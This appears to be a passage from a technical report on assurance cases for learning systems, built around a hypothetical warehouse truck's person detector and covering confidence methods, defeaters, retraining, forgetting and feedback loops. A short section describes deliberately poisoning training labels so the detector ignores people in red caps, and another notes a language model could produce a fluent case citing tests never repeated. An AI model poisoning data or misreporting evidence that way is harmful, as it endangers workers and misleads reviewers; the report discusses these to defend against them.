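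Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, offer a more detailed procedure, which they apply to software that shortlists job applicants. They adapt a hazard analysis from safety engineering. For explainability, one loss to avoid is that users can't get an understandable reason for a decision. A wrong explanation is a hazard that could lead to this loss, and its possible causes include an unsuitable explanation method and unsuitable data. They derive requirements from these causes and give a way to verify each requirement.

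One requirement is that the system display how faithful its explanations are, meaning whether the factors it presents as important really influenced the result. A system could meet this requirement even if the score it displayed was very low. Zhou and Chen treat low faithfulness as a hazard but set no minimum score. Instead, they require the explanation to be redone if users are not satisfied with it.

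Ethics validators and regulators review the whole case in a similar way, commenting on the supplier's answers until they are satisfied, so two validators with different expectations could accept different systems. The account of the shortlisting software describes this procedure but reports no measurements of bias or faithfulness, so it is weak evidence that the procedure makes hiring fairer.

Safety limits also involve judgement, but engineers usually have more to base them on. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the views of experts and users to set them. The warehouse could compare its truck with human forklift drivers. Comparing the shortlisting software with human recruiters would be less helpful, because being no more biased than the recruiters is not enough if the recruiters are biased.

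People can also disagree about the goal itself. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 50 of the women and 30 of the men are qualified. If the software shortlists exactly the qualified applicants, it selects 50% of the women and only 30% of the men. To shortlist the same number of people at equal rates, it would have to select 40 from each group, which means rejecting ten qualified women and accepting ten unqualified men. Some people would call the first result fair and others the second, and more testing can't settle this because both sides can agree on all the numbers.

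The kind of participation Burr and Leslie propose can reveal such a disagreement about fairness before anyone builds the software, but someone still has to choose a definition. The assurance case can then replace "The system is fair" with a testable claim, such as "The system shortlists qualified women and qualified men at the same rate", and record who chose this definition and why. An applicant who prefers equal selection rates could accept all the evidence for that claim and still consider the system unfair.

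## How far an assurance case can be believed

People who agree on what a claim should say must still decide how strongly to believe it. The truck's assurance case contains five claims and eight assumptions, and the site manager needs to know whether they justify letting the truck drive among people. One way to judge this is to calculate the probability that a claim is true. The other is to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim could be false or the evidence may not support it, and deal with each one.

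### A probability for one claim

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, calculated the probability that an assurance claim holds for an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself. The claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. Nobody can check the claim directly during taxiing, because the only measurement of the distance is the network's estimate, which may be wrong.

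The researchers therefore built a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates the probabilities of unknown quantities over time. It divides the width of the runway into nine strips and calculates the probability *q*ᵢ that the aircraft is in strip *i*. The calculation combines the aircraft's probable position one step earlier, the estimates that the controller was steering by, and the current camera image, which a set of 280 decision trees converts into a probability for each strip. A further variable records whether the image is unlike the training data, in which case it is poor evidence of position. Strips 2 to 8 lie within 2 metres of the centreline, so the probability that the claim is true is

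P(distance < 2 m) = *q*₂ + *q*₃ + … + *q*₈.

All the data came from a flight simulator, which records the aircraft's true position. The researchers used about 37,000 images to set the model's probabilities, and in one test scenario the sum came to about 95%. The model also forecasts the next two seconds, because an aircraft that crosses the 2-metre line could leave the runway in about that time. The claim counts as false once the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, and the aircraft can then slow down or stop. Engineers used their judgement to set the 30% threshold, balancing the risk of leaving the runway against the risk of stopping too often.

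The Bayesian model was most useful when the neural network worked badly. A network trained in clear weather and tested under an overcast sky recognised only 1% of the cases when the aircraft was outside the limit. The Bayesian model recognised 99% of them, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases when the aircraft was inside the limit. In another test, in clear weather shortly before noon, the Bayesian model recognised 80% of the violations and the neural network recognised 20%.

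The 95% is the probability that the aircraft is in the right place at one moment, not that it will complete its journey safely, and the claim does not cover obstacles on the runway. The figure also depends on how closely the simulator resembles a real airport. Asaadi and colleagues say that their validation was not exhaustive and that the software used for the calculation needs its own assurance. A similar model could calculate the probability that someone is in the truck's path.

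### Confidence in a whole argument

Other methods start from the argument. Assessors estimate their confidence in each item of evidence, and a formula combines these estimates into a confidence figure for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway of NASA (2016) examined 12 such methods from 15 papers in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reproduced the papers' examples where they could, then changed them slightly to see whether the results still made sense. They found an implausible result for nine of the methods. They could not test the other three this way because the papers contained no usable example.

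One method scores how sufficient the evidence for a claim is. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and good evidence about all of them, and the main safety claim scored 0.801. They then replaced the evidence about one hazard with clearly inadequate evidence. The score fell only to 0.765, which is still acceptable under the method. Next, they merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.079.

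Six methods let good evidence obscure missing or contrary evidence, and three gave very different results when an analyst changed only how the hazards were grouped. In another method, lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. For the truck, this kind of error could let excellent brake tests make up for a detector that overlooks people in dim light.

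These counterexamples show that the methods can fail, but not how often they would fail in practice. Graydon and Holloway argue that a method's supporters must show that it works, and that worked examples can't do this. They also warn that a precise figure may persuade readers more than it should.

### Looking for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) had seen ordinary assurance cases struggle with autonomous systems based on machine learning. In *Assurance 2.0*, they proposed a method that makes the search for defeaters central. Reviewers write counterclaims, and even whole cases against the system, to avoid noticing only what supports it.

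*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. Reviewers have to show that the defeater is mistaken, change the system or the case so that it no longer applies, or accept it as a residual doubt. They may accept it only if they can show that the risk is negligible.

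Against claim 3 in the truck's case (at most 8 misses in 10,000 encounters, based on a replay of 3,744 recordings), reviewers might raise the following defeaters:

- **The recordings came from the truck's log.** This is a serious undercutting defeater, since the log omits anyone the detector missed. The operator could answer it by having staff pick out every encounter from ceiling-camera footage, whether or not the truck reacted.
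- **Some recordings were in the training data.** This also undercuts the claim. Suppose the operator compares the two sets and finds 200 encounters in both. The remaining 3,544 rule out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates of about 8.5 in 10,000 or more. The claim lacks sufficient support until the operator has replayed another 200 encounters without a miss.
- **On Wednesday, a worker reported that the truck drove past her without slowing down.** This may rebut the claim. Version 47 had handled about 200 encounters by then. Even if its true miss rate were exactly 8 in 10,000, it would have a 15% chance of at least one miss in that time, so one miss doesn't disprove the claim. But the operator can't call the risk negligible. If the footage shows that she was behind a barrier, the defeater fails. If she was in the aisle, the operator has to find the cause, and should slow the truck down or take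 it out of service until then.
- **The ceiling cameras are off for ten minutes a month for cleaning.** The replay would omit any encounter in those minutes. If cleaning takes place at random times, there is no reason to expect more misses then, and the operator could accept this as a residual doubt.

This list is more useful to the site manager than a single percentage because the operator can act on each entry. But it contains only what somebody thought of. If no reviewer thinks of dark winter coats, the case will look complete without them. Reviewers also have to decide how strong the evidence must be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks and found that the method leaves such thresholds to practitioners.

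### Probabilities after defeaters

Assurance 2.0 also allows the use of probabilities. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), assessors calculate them only after judging the argument logically sound and dealing with its defeaters. The calculation depends on how the supporting claims relate to each other. The last example in the table applies the method to the truck, and the others come from the report.

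| Relation between the supporting claims | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They support the same conclusion independently | Multiply the doubts | Confidence of 95% from testing and 90% from code analysis leaves a doubt of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Take a weighted average | 60% of the risk at 90% confidence, 30% at 95% and 10% at 80% give 90.5% |
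| All of them have to hold, one after another | Multiply the confidences | 95% for detection and 95% for braking give about 90% |

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidences as a general method. They now recommend it only in special cases, because it makes confidence in the top claim of any large argument very low.

Assessors then multiply the result by their confidence that the supporting claims are related in the assumed way. In the first example, 90% confidence that testing and code analysis are independent and sufficient reduces the result from 99.5% to just under 90%. That is less than the 95% from testing alone, although analysing the code can't have made the software worse. The final figure therefore makes sense only as a cautious lower limit.

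The report replies to Graydon and Holloway that one very weak claim among many strong ones could not mislead assessors, because they would reject the argument as unsound before calculating anything. This is a fair answer, but it relies on the assessors rather than the formula to catch the weak claim. With equal weights, 19 claims at 95% and one at 5% still average 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that most methods, including theirs, are not very sensitive to a single weak claim.

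One reply to the objection about grouping hazards is that it is contrived, because the parts of an argument should follow natural divisions. Weighting each hazard by its risk is a better answer. Suppose two hazards carry equal risk and have confidences of 95% and 50%, so the average is 72.5%. Splitting the first hazard into ten parts, each with 95% confidence, raises the average to 90.9% if every part weighs as much as the second hazard. If the ten parts share the first hazard's original weight, the average stays at 72.5%. The assessors still have to estimate how much of the risk belongs to each hazard.

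Bloomfield and Rushby give historical examples for and against using numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

### The Nimrod case and confirmation bias

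The best-known failure of a safety case concerns the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave (2009), who examined the causes of the fire for the British government in *The Nimrod Review*, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

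The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise and missed the main dangers. The review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The finding is therefore evidence against badly made cases more than against the method, though nobody can test what a better case would have achieved.

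Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to discourage people from presuming safety. The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to the UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), but this was one of the four it rejected. In his speech *Zen and safety cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he said the military system had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The warehouse operator could make the same mistake much faster. After 46 detectors without an accident, it would be easy to treat the case for the 47th as a formality.

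Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues more generally that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest, a tendency known as confirmation bias. The regulator may then adopt the same view instead of challenging it. In the System Safety Mailing List's thread *NYTimes* (2014), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't have this problem on a large scale. His question suggests that the bias isn't specific to safety cases, but he offered no data on how common it is in either group.

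Hawkins accepts the criticism and proposes that people writing an assurance case stop after each level of the argument to look for challenges to it. They should also start early enough for the answers to influence the design. He illustrates this procedure with an insulin pump, but a worked example can't show that people who follow it are less biased.

### Evidence that cases improve safety

There is little evidence that assurance cases make systems safer. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) describe the evidence for the value of assurance cases as "poor", although all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. The main review they found relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Odu and colleagues report that a survey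 of 20 studies on expressing assurance arguments in formal logic likewise found that most speculated about the benefits.

Habli and colleagues point out that good evidence would be hard to get for any safety method. Companies keep their cases confidential, and few would pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Safety cases should also be compared with other uses of the same money, such as following a strict technical standard, because writing a case takes engineers' time away from other safety work.

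There is little more evidence about reviewers' judgement. Among the 12 methods that Graydon and Holloway examined, only two came with any empirical assessment:

- In an experiment, 31 Master's students rated the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student rated the same argument again, the typical difference was between 0.62 and 1.03 points, depending on the type of argument. The typical difference between the students' ratings and the method's results was 0.66 to 1.10 points. The method therefore agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with themselves, but the researchers had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters.
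- In a survey, 21 safety experts watched a presentation of the other method. Thirteen agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, and eight were neutral. This measured their opinion of the method, not their accuracy when using it.

Neither study tested whether an assurance case helps a reviewer find a mistake. To test this, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about the truck, with a planted flaw such as test recordings that were also in the training data. One group would get the evidence as an assurance case and the other as an ordinary test report, and the researchers would count how many reviewers in each group noticed the flaw.

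### Language models as authors and reviewers

Writing a case takes a lot of work, and the warehouse would need 52 a year, so its operator might want to have a language model write them. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found 14 works on such uses. Seven covered writing arguments or parts of them, six covered finding possible defeaters, and four covered translating arguments into a formal language, with some covering more than one use. Eight included a study of how well the models performed.

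Four studies tested models' knowledge of the notation, for example by asking how many elements a diagram can contain. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing them doesn't make anyone good at judging safety. Six others tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully matched more than half of the human ones. However, the examples in these studies were small. They also came from academic papers and were older than the models, so the models may have seen them in training.

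Graydon and Lehman concluded in May 2025 that nobody had demonstrated that the approach works. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the studies' results are weak evidence of what a current model can do. The objection to the studies' design still applies, because a good match with a published example doesn't show that engineers who use a model will build safer systems. Those engineers would have to supervise the model's output, which is a different task from writing a case, and nobody knew how well people do it. Radiologists accepted wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment, which is a reason for caution.

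Automation could also remove the struggle of preparing a case, which is the part of the work that does the most good. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) distinguishes people who produce a good case because of the struggle from those who produce one despite it. On the oil platform that Wilkinson described, people noticed the missing shutdown valves while preparing the case. Bloomfield still expects that engineers will one day have to justify not using AI, as they now have to justify using it.

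A model-written case can also have gaps that are hard to see. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) treat a case as a network of linked elements. They use the pattern of links to predict missing links and to tell human-written cases from model-written ones. They warn that a generated case may look valid but lack links to its evidence. For the truck, a model could change "version 47" to "version 48" throughout the case and produce a fluent document even if nobody had repeated the tests.

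Asking a model for defeaters carries less risk than asking it to write the assurance case. A reviewer loses only a few minutes on an irrelevant defeater, and a relevant one, such as dark winter coats, may teach the operator something important. But reviewers may stop looking for defeaters themselves once they have the model's list.

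## What continuous learning does to the evidence

When version 48 of the detector replaces version 47, the operator has to decide which parts of the truck's assurance case to keep, which to check again and which to replace.

### Which parts of the case survive

| Part of the truck's case | Status under version 48 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The need to stop for people, and the limit of 1 failure in 1,000 encounters | Survives | Both come from the site's risk assessment |
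| Hazard analysis (the list of ways the truck could hurt someone) | Survives if the detector's task is the same | It doesn't depend on how well the detector works |
| Tests of the brakes and the light sensor | Survive | Retraining doesn't touch these parts |
| The 3,744 recorded encounters | Recheck | Some may have entered the training data |
| Assumption that the recordings represent this week's encounters | Recheck | The season or the floor plan may have changed |
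| Assumptions about dummies, untested light levels and the truck's computer | Recheck | They may hold for one set of parameters and not for another |
| Results of the replay and of the 897 staged encounters | Void | They describe the old parameters |
| Version 47's fingerprint in the log | Void | The truck has loaded a different file |

Retraining can leave the hazard analysis incomplete by changing the detector's task. Once the labels reflect the site manager's rule about forklift drivers, the truck will stop where it used to give way. A vehicle behind it could then run into it, and the old analysis may not include that hazard.

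The void results still apply to version 47, so they become useful again if the operator reinstalls it. The operator has to repeat the tests for version 48. A computer can replay the recordings overnight, but the 897 staged encounters would take about 30 hours every week if each took two minutes.

Reusing the same recordings also weakens the evidence they provide. If version 48 fails the replay, the operator may retrain it and test it again on those recordings. A detector just bad enough to fail the standard has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If ten such detectors were tested and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about 40%. New recordings would solve this, but an operator who sets aside a tenth of each week's 700 encounters for testing needs more than a year to collect 3,744.

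### What one week of use can show

Experience in use is evidence too, and retraining cuts it short. If version 48 handles all of its 700 encounters correctly, the formula for tests without failures gives the failure probability that this record rules out at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)^700 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/700) ≈ 0.0043, or about 1 in 234.

The operator's limit is 1 failure in 1,000. A detector that failed exactly that often would have about a 50% chance of a week without failures, so a perfect week is weak evidence that version 48 meets the limit. The result also arrives on Sunday night, just before version 49 replaces version 48.

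| Time between versions | Encounters per version | Failure probability ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 1 in 34 |
| 1 week | 700 | 1 in 234 |
| 30 days | 3,000 | 1 in 1,002 |
| 1 year | 36,500 | About 1 in 12,200 |

Running the same version on more trucks also helps. Five trucks would have 3,500 encounters a week, enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, if their warehouses are similar enough to count as one setting.

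After a year without a failure, the truck has handled 36,400 encounters across 52 versions. This rules out an average failure probability of about 1 in 12,000 or more, which is good evidence about the retraining process. But the total is no better as evidence about any single version than that version's own 700 encounters, unless the operator has a reason to think that the versions are alike. A version with a failure probability of 1 in 234 would still have had a 5% chance of completing its week without a failure.

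### Carrying evidence over from earlier versions

The usual reason is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much this belief is worth. Suppose the old version's failure probability is known to be *p*_old, and the assessor is confident to degree *c* that the new version fails no more often. In the worst case, the new version fails exactly as often as the old one if the belief is right, and on every demand if it is wrong. Its expected failure probability is then at most

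*c* · *p*_old + (1 − *c*) · 1 = 1 − *c*(1 − *p*_old).

Suppose an old detector fails in 1 of 1,250 encounters. If the operator is completely certain about the update, the figure for the updated detector stays at 1 in 1,250. It rises to 1 in 556 with 99.9% confidence and to 1 in 93 with 99% confidence. Even a small doubt about the update can therefore affect the figure more than the evidence about the old detector does.

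This bound is harsh because it uses no tests of the new version, and a few successful encounters would show that the detector doesn't fail every time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao et al., 2020) combines evidence from the old version with tests of the new one for self-driving cars. In its example, the first version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support a limit of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. An assessor who is certain that the second version is no worse needs no further driving. An assessor who is 99% confident of this needs the second version to drive about 19 million miles without a fatality, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million.

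The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the first version needed because the first assessment started from a strong belief that the engineers had met their safety goal. For the second version, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the first.

A more recent calculation gives old evidence a modest value. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object that assessors tend to either reuse old evidence in full or discard it. They consider a car that has driven through winter and now faces summer, and assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. At that rate, ten days of the truck's old record would replace a little over one day of new testing. However, the car's software stays the same in the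 example, and the researchers leave software changes to future work.

These calculations need a log of which version handled each encounter and what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs without the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. If the truck's log counted false stops and missed people together, an update that halved false stops but doubled missed people could look like an improvement because the total fell.

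No formula provides confidence that an update is no worse than the version it replaces. Knowledge of how updates go wrong, and how often, is a better basis for that confidence than past improvement. Past improvement is a poor basis because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a system can improve over many updates and still get worse with the latest one.

### Forgetting

Training on new examples can make a model worse at what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured this in planners, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the vehicle's path. They trained each planner on seven groups of recorded driving scenarios, one after another, and tested it in a simulator. One planner passed 48 of 56 scenarios at the start. After the seven updates, it failed 28 of those 48 and passed only two of the eight it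 had failed before. Most of the damage came from the last update, on a group labelled "stationary".

The researchers froze the original network and trained only small added modules with 0.61% as many parameters. An operator therefore can't assume that a small update is safe.

A common remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier training into each update. With 512 stored examples from each completed group, the same planner lost one scenario and gained two, but on a larger set of 630 scenarios it scored slightly below the version it started from (0.820 against 0.851). Replay also gave no protection when the "stationary" group came first, because nothing had been stored yet. Li and colleagues simulated the stream of updates by regrouping existing recordings, and their training recipe may have contributed to the collapse. The figures therefore don't predict how often real updates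 fail.

Language models also forget. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training the model Qwen3 on medical questions lowered its score on a mathematics test by 32.5 percentage points. Choosing the training examples more carefully reduced the loss to 2.5 points. Replaying a small amount of earlier material can also prevent most of the loss. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), when earlier material made up 6.25% of each training batch, one model's extra loss fell from 13.1 points to 1.1, though only in the gentler of the training conditions. According to *Thomson* (2026), large models usually lose particular abilities gradually, which is harder to detect than a collapse.

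A model that gets worse at an old task sometimes still contains what it learned about that task. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites work in which brief training on a few old examples restored the lost performance. This could make the truck's detector easier to repair, but the detector will keep missing people until it is repaired.

For the truck, replay would mean keeping some summer footage in every winter training set. A rule that deletes all footage after 24 hours would make that impossible.

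### Better on average, worse in particular cases

An update can improve a system's average performance and still cause errors in cases the previous version got right, which researchers call negative flips. Suppose version 47 misses 8 people in 10,000 encounters and version 48 misses 6. All six may be people kneeling in the same aisle whom version 47 would have detected.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for negative flips in successive releases of openly available language models. Depending on the model, the older version solved 43 to 125 of a set of programming tasks, and the newer version failed 10 to 17 of those. In a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the rates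 may differ for the largest models.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict the flips, for example from the new model's confidence or the difference between its output and the old model's. The best predictor depended on the task and the pair of versions, so an operator has no general way to identify the cases that need retesting. Retesting only borderline cases isn't enough, because *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that flips can also affect cases the old model classified with high confidence.

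An average pass rate can change little even when many individual results improve or get worse. In one set of Li and colleagues' experiments, a typical update changed the result for 26% to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it was trained on, while the overall pass rate on those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. Some of this change is due to chance, since two training runs that differed only in their random seed gave different results on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. The truck's operator should therefore compare versions 47 and 48 encounter by encounter, and have someone review every case in which only version 47 detected a person.

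### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. The truck's operator could create one by letting the detector label its own footage to save money. If seven kneeling people pass in a week and the detector misses two, the new training set contains five kneeling people labelled as people and two labelled as empty floor. The next version learns from these labels and may miss more kneeling people. If the detector also labels the test recordings, the replay will count such misses as correct.

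People's behaviour can also create a feedback loop, even when every label is right. After the truck fails to stop in aisle 4, workers may avoid that aisle. Later footage then shows hardly anyone there, so the detector gets little training data from the place where it most needs to improve. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of methods for producing safety evidence, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) call it "especially pernicious" when inputs change because people react to the model.

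Models that generate text or images have a version of this problem called model collapse, in which training on generated material makes them worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes model collapse from forgetting, which results from interference between old and new tasks. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because replaying old footage protects the truck's detector from forgetting summer clothes but also preserves the detector's mistakes if it produced the old labels.

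The amended Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers these loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale or first use. Developers must remove the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The article gives no method for measuring a loop and no limit on how strong one may be.

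The Spanish guideline repeats this requirement and applies it to scheduled retraining too, but most of the advice that follows is about drift and forgetting. AESIA recommends replay, among other techniques, and regularly measuring how much each update harms earlier skills. Its example is a system that helps police detect false crime reports. When officers find that the system was wrong, they enter the correct answer, and an anonymised copy can go into later training.

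Such corrections weaken a feedback loop only where somebody notices the error. If the system marks a genuine report as false and the police drop the case, nobody may find out, and the training data will include corrections only for the mistakes that came to light. To find such errors, the provider could investigate a random sample of reports regardless of how the system classified them. In the warehouse, staff could label a random sample of ceiling-camera footage without seeing the detector's output.

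### Poisoned data

Someone can also corrupt the training data on purpose. A worker who is tired of waiting for the truck could label people in red caps as empty floor. Seven false labels would make up 1% of a week's encounters. Whether that is enough to make the detector miss people in red caps depends on the detector and the training method. The tests in the truck's case might not reveal the problem, because the poisoned detector can pass the replay perfectly if nobody in the 3,744 recordings wears a red cap.

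An attacker has one training set to corrupt if the model is locked, but 52 a year if it is retrained weekly. Replay, which reuses stored examples in each update, can make the damage last, because a poisoned example in the store returns every time. Reinstalling an earlier version of the model would then help only until the next retraining.

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data. The provision is mainly about "unauthorised third parties", and a worker whose job is to label footage may not be one. The operator could have two people independently label a sample of the clips, and could also search the training data for groups of similar images with unexpected labels.

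### Changes that the truck's maker does not make

So far, the operator has known when the detector changed. Suppose the truck also sends pictures to a general-purpose model on a supplier's computers to check whether anyone looks about to step into the aisle. If the supplier replaces that model overnight, the truck behaves differently even though neither its maker nor its operator has changed anything. The test results for this function no longer apply, and the fingerprint in the truck's log won't show the replacement, because the truck never loads the supplier's parameters.

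Sheng and Lu show, using real releases, that an older model's results can't be assumed to hold for a newer one. Many of the signals they tested require access to a model's internal values, which suppliers of closed models don't provide. Customers of these suppliers can only send the same test questions again and compare the answers, and they have to know when to do so.

Components other than the main model can also change. Many assistants use a retriever, a separate model that finds relevant documents for the assistant to read. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the losses on individual queries when someone replaces the retriever with an independently trained one.

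Memory is harder to classify because the truck's parameters stay fixed while its map of places to slow down grows. A test with an empty map therefore shows little about the truck after a month of use. The map can also create its own feedback loop. Where the detector misses people, it adds nothing to the map, so the truck keeps driving at full speed in those places.

A definition of change that looks only at parameters misses all of this, because the parameter file stays the same. The AI Act's definition of training data has the same gap, since it covers only data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters". Under the Act, then, entries in the map are not training data, and someone who fills the map with false entries is not poisoning a training set. The entries may count as input data, which the Act defines as the data a system bases its output on.

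The Act's definition of a substantial modification is wider, because it refers to a change to the AI system and doesn't mention parameters. A growing memory could qualify if the first assessment had not foreseen it and the change affected compliance. But an inspector who compares only parameter files would have no reason to check whether the memory had changed.

A more useful test is whether the system can now respond differently to the same input. This test covers changes to stored memory, the documents an assistant can search, the instructions it receives and the threshold at which the truck stops. Ashmore and colleagues recommended in 2019 that developers record a model's internal state along with its inputs if that state can change. Otherwise, investigators can't explain an accident.

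### Methods for updating safely since 2019

The same survey listed methods for putting a learned model into service and found only two that supported updating it. Ashmore and colleagues thought this might be because few manufacturers, if any, had large numbers of autonomous systems in use. The techniques they described deal with installing the update. A vehicle can park in a safe place during installation, or run two copies of the software and update one while the other drives. This protects the truck from a half-installed detector, but the new detector may still perform worse than the last one even if it is installed correctly.

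In later experiments, Li and colleagues judged planners partly by comparing their planned paths with the path a human driver had taken in a recording. By this measure, 6 of 12 updated versions of one planner were better than the original, but all 12 scored lower in the simulator, where the planner's actions affected what happened next. The truck's replay has a similar weakness, because a recording can't show how an encounter would have continued if the truck had braked later. Li and colleagues recommend using simulator results to decide whether to install an update, and always comparing the update with the version in service. None of the 24 series of updates in their main experiment measurably improved on that version in the simulator.

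Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to guarantee in advance that an update won't cause forgetting. They calculate a region *T* around the current parameters such that, for every set of parameters θ′ in *T*,

average error of *f*(*x*; θ′) on the old task ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest acceptable error. The region gives each parameter a permitted interval. To check it, the software calculates limits on the outputs of all the networks in the region at once, much as abstract interpretation does for all permitted versions of an image. Training can then use any data and any method. If it pushes a parameter out of its interval, the software moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

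Because the guarantee holds for any new data, it holds for poisoned data too. But it covers only the average error on the old task, so a detector could satisfy the guarantee and still learn to ignore people in red caps. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the detector will learn anything new.

The method also falls far short of the truck's requirements. The researchers tested it on handwritten digits, small photographs and the classification of short texts. For the photographs, they changed only the network's last layer after the first task. In deeper networks the calculated limits become looser, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change.

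The number of test examples is another obstacle. One of the paper's formulas adds a safety margin of √(ln(1/β) / 2*N*) to the measured error, where *N* is the number of examples and 1 − β is the confidence. With the truck's 3,744 recordings and 95% confidence, the margin alone is 2%, while claim 3 allows a miss rate of only 0.08%. Reducing the margin to 0.08% would take about 2.3 million recordings. With the formula for tests without failures, 3,744 recordings would be enough, but the software would then have to prove that every detector in the region handles all of them correctly.

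Even then, the proof would cover only changes to the parameters. The truck's map could go on growing outside it.

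## Freezing the model or limiting what it can do

The surest way to keep a model's test results valid is to stop the model from changing, and aviation regulators currently take this approach. Another way is to let the model change but add a simpler part to the system that can override it. On the truck, that part could be a laser scanner that stops the wheels when anything gets too close, regardless of the camera detector's output.

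### Aviation: frozen models only

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper isn't binding, but it shows manufacturers what evidence EASA is likely to want. It covers learning in which "the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval, but not online learning processes". This doesn't forbid online learning, but the practical effect is nearly the same, because a manufacturer with an online learner has no agreed list of evidence to collect.

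The truck's weekly retraining would count as offline learning. But the guidance assumes that the model in use is the one that was approved, so each Monday's detector would need its own evidence.

EASA also limits how much can depend on a frozen model. Aviation engineers give each component a level from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, down to E, for failures with no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept a model only at level C or below if it was trained on labelled data, and only at level D if it was trained on unlabelled data. Level C covers "major" failures, which reduce safety margins but shouldn't kill anyone. By this measure, a detector that was the only protection against a fatal collision would be unacceptable even if it were never retrained.

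EASA is turning the guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, which it presents as a response to the AI Act, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular fields of aviation.

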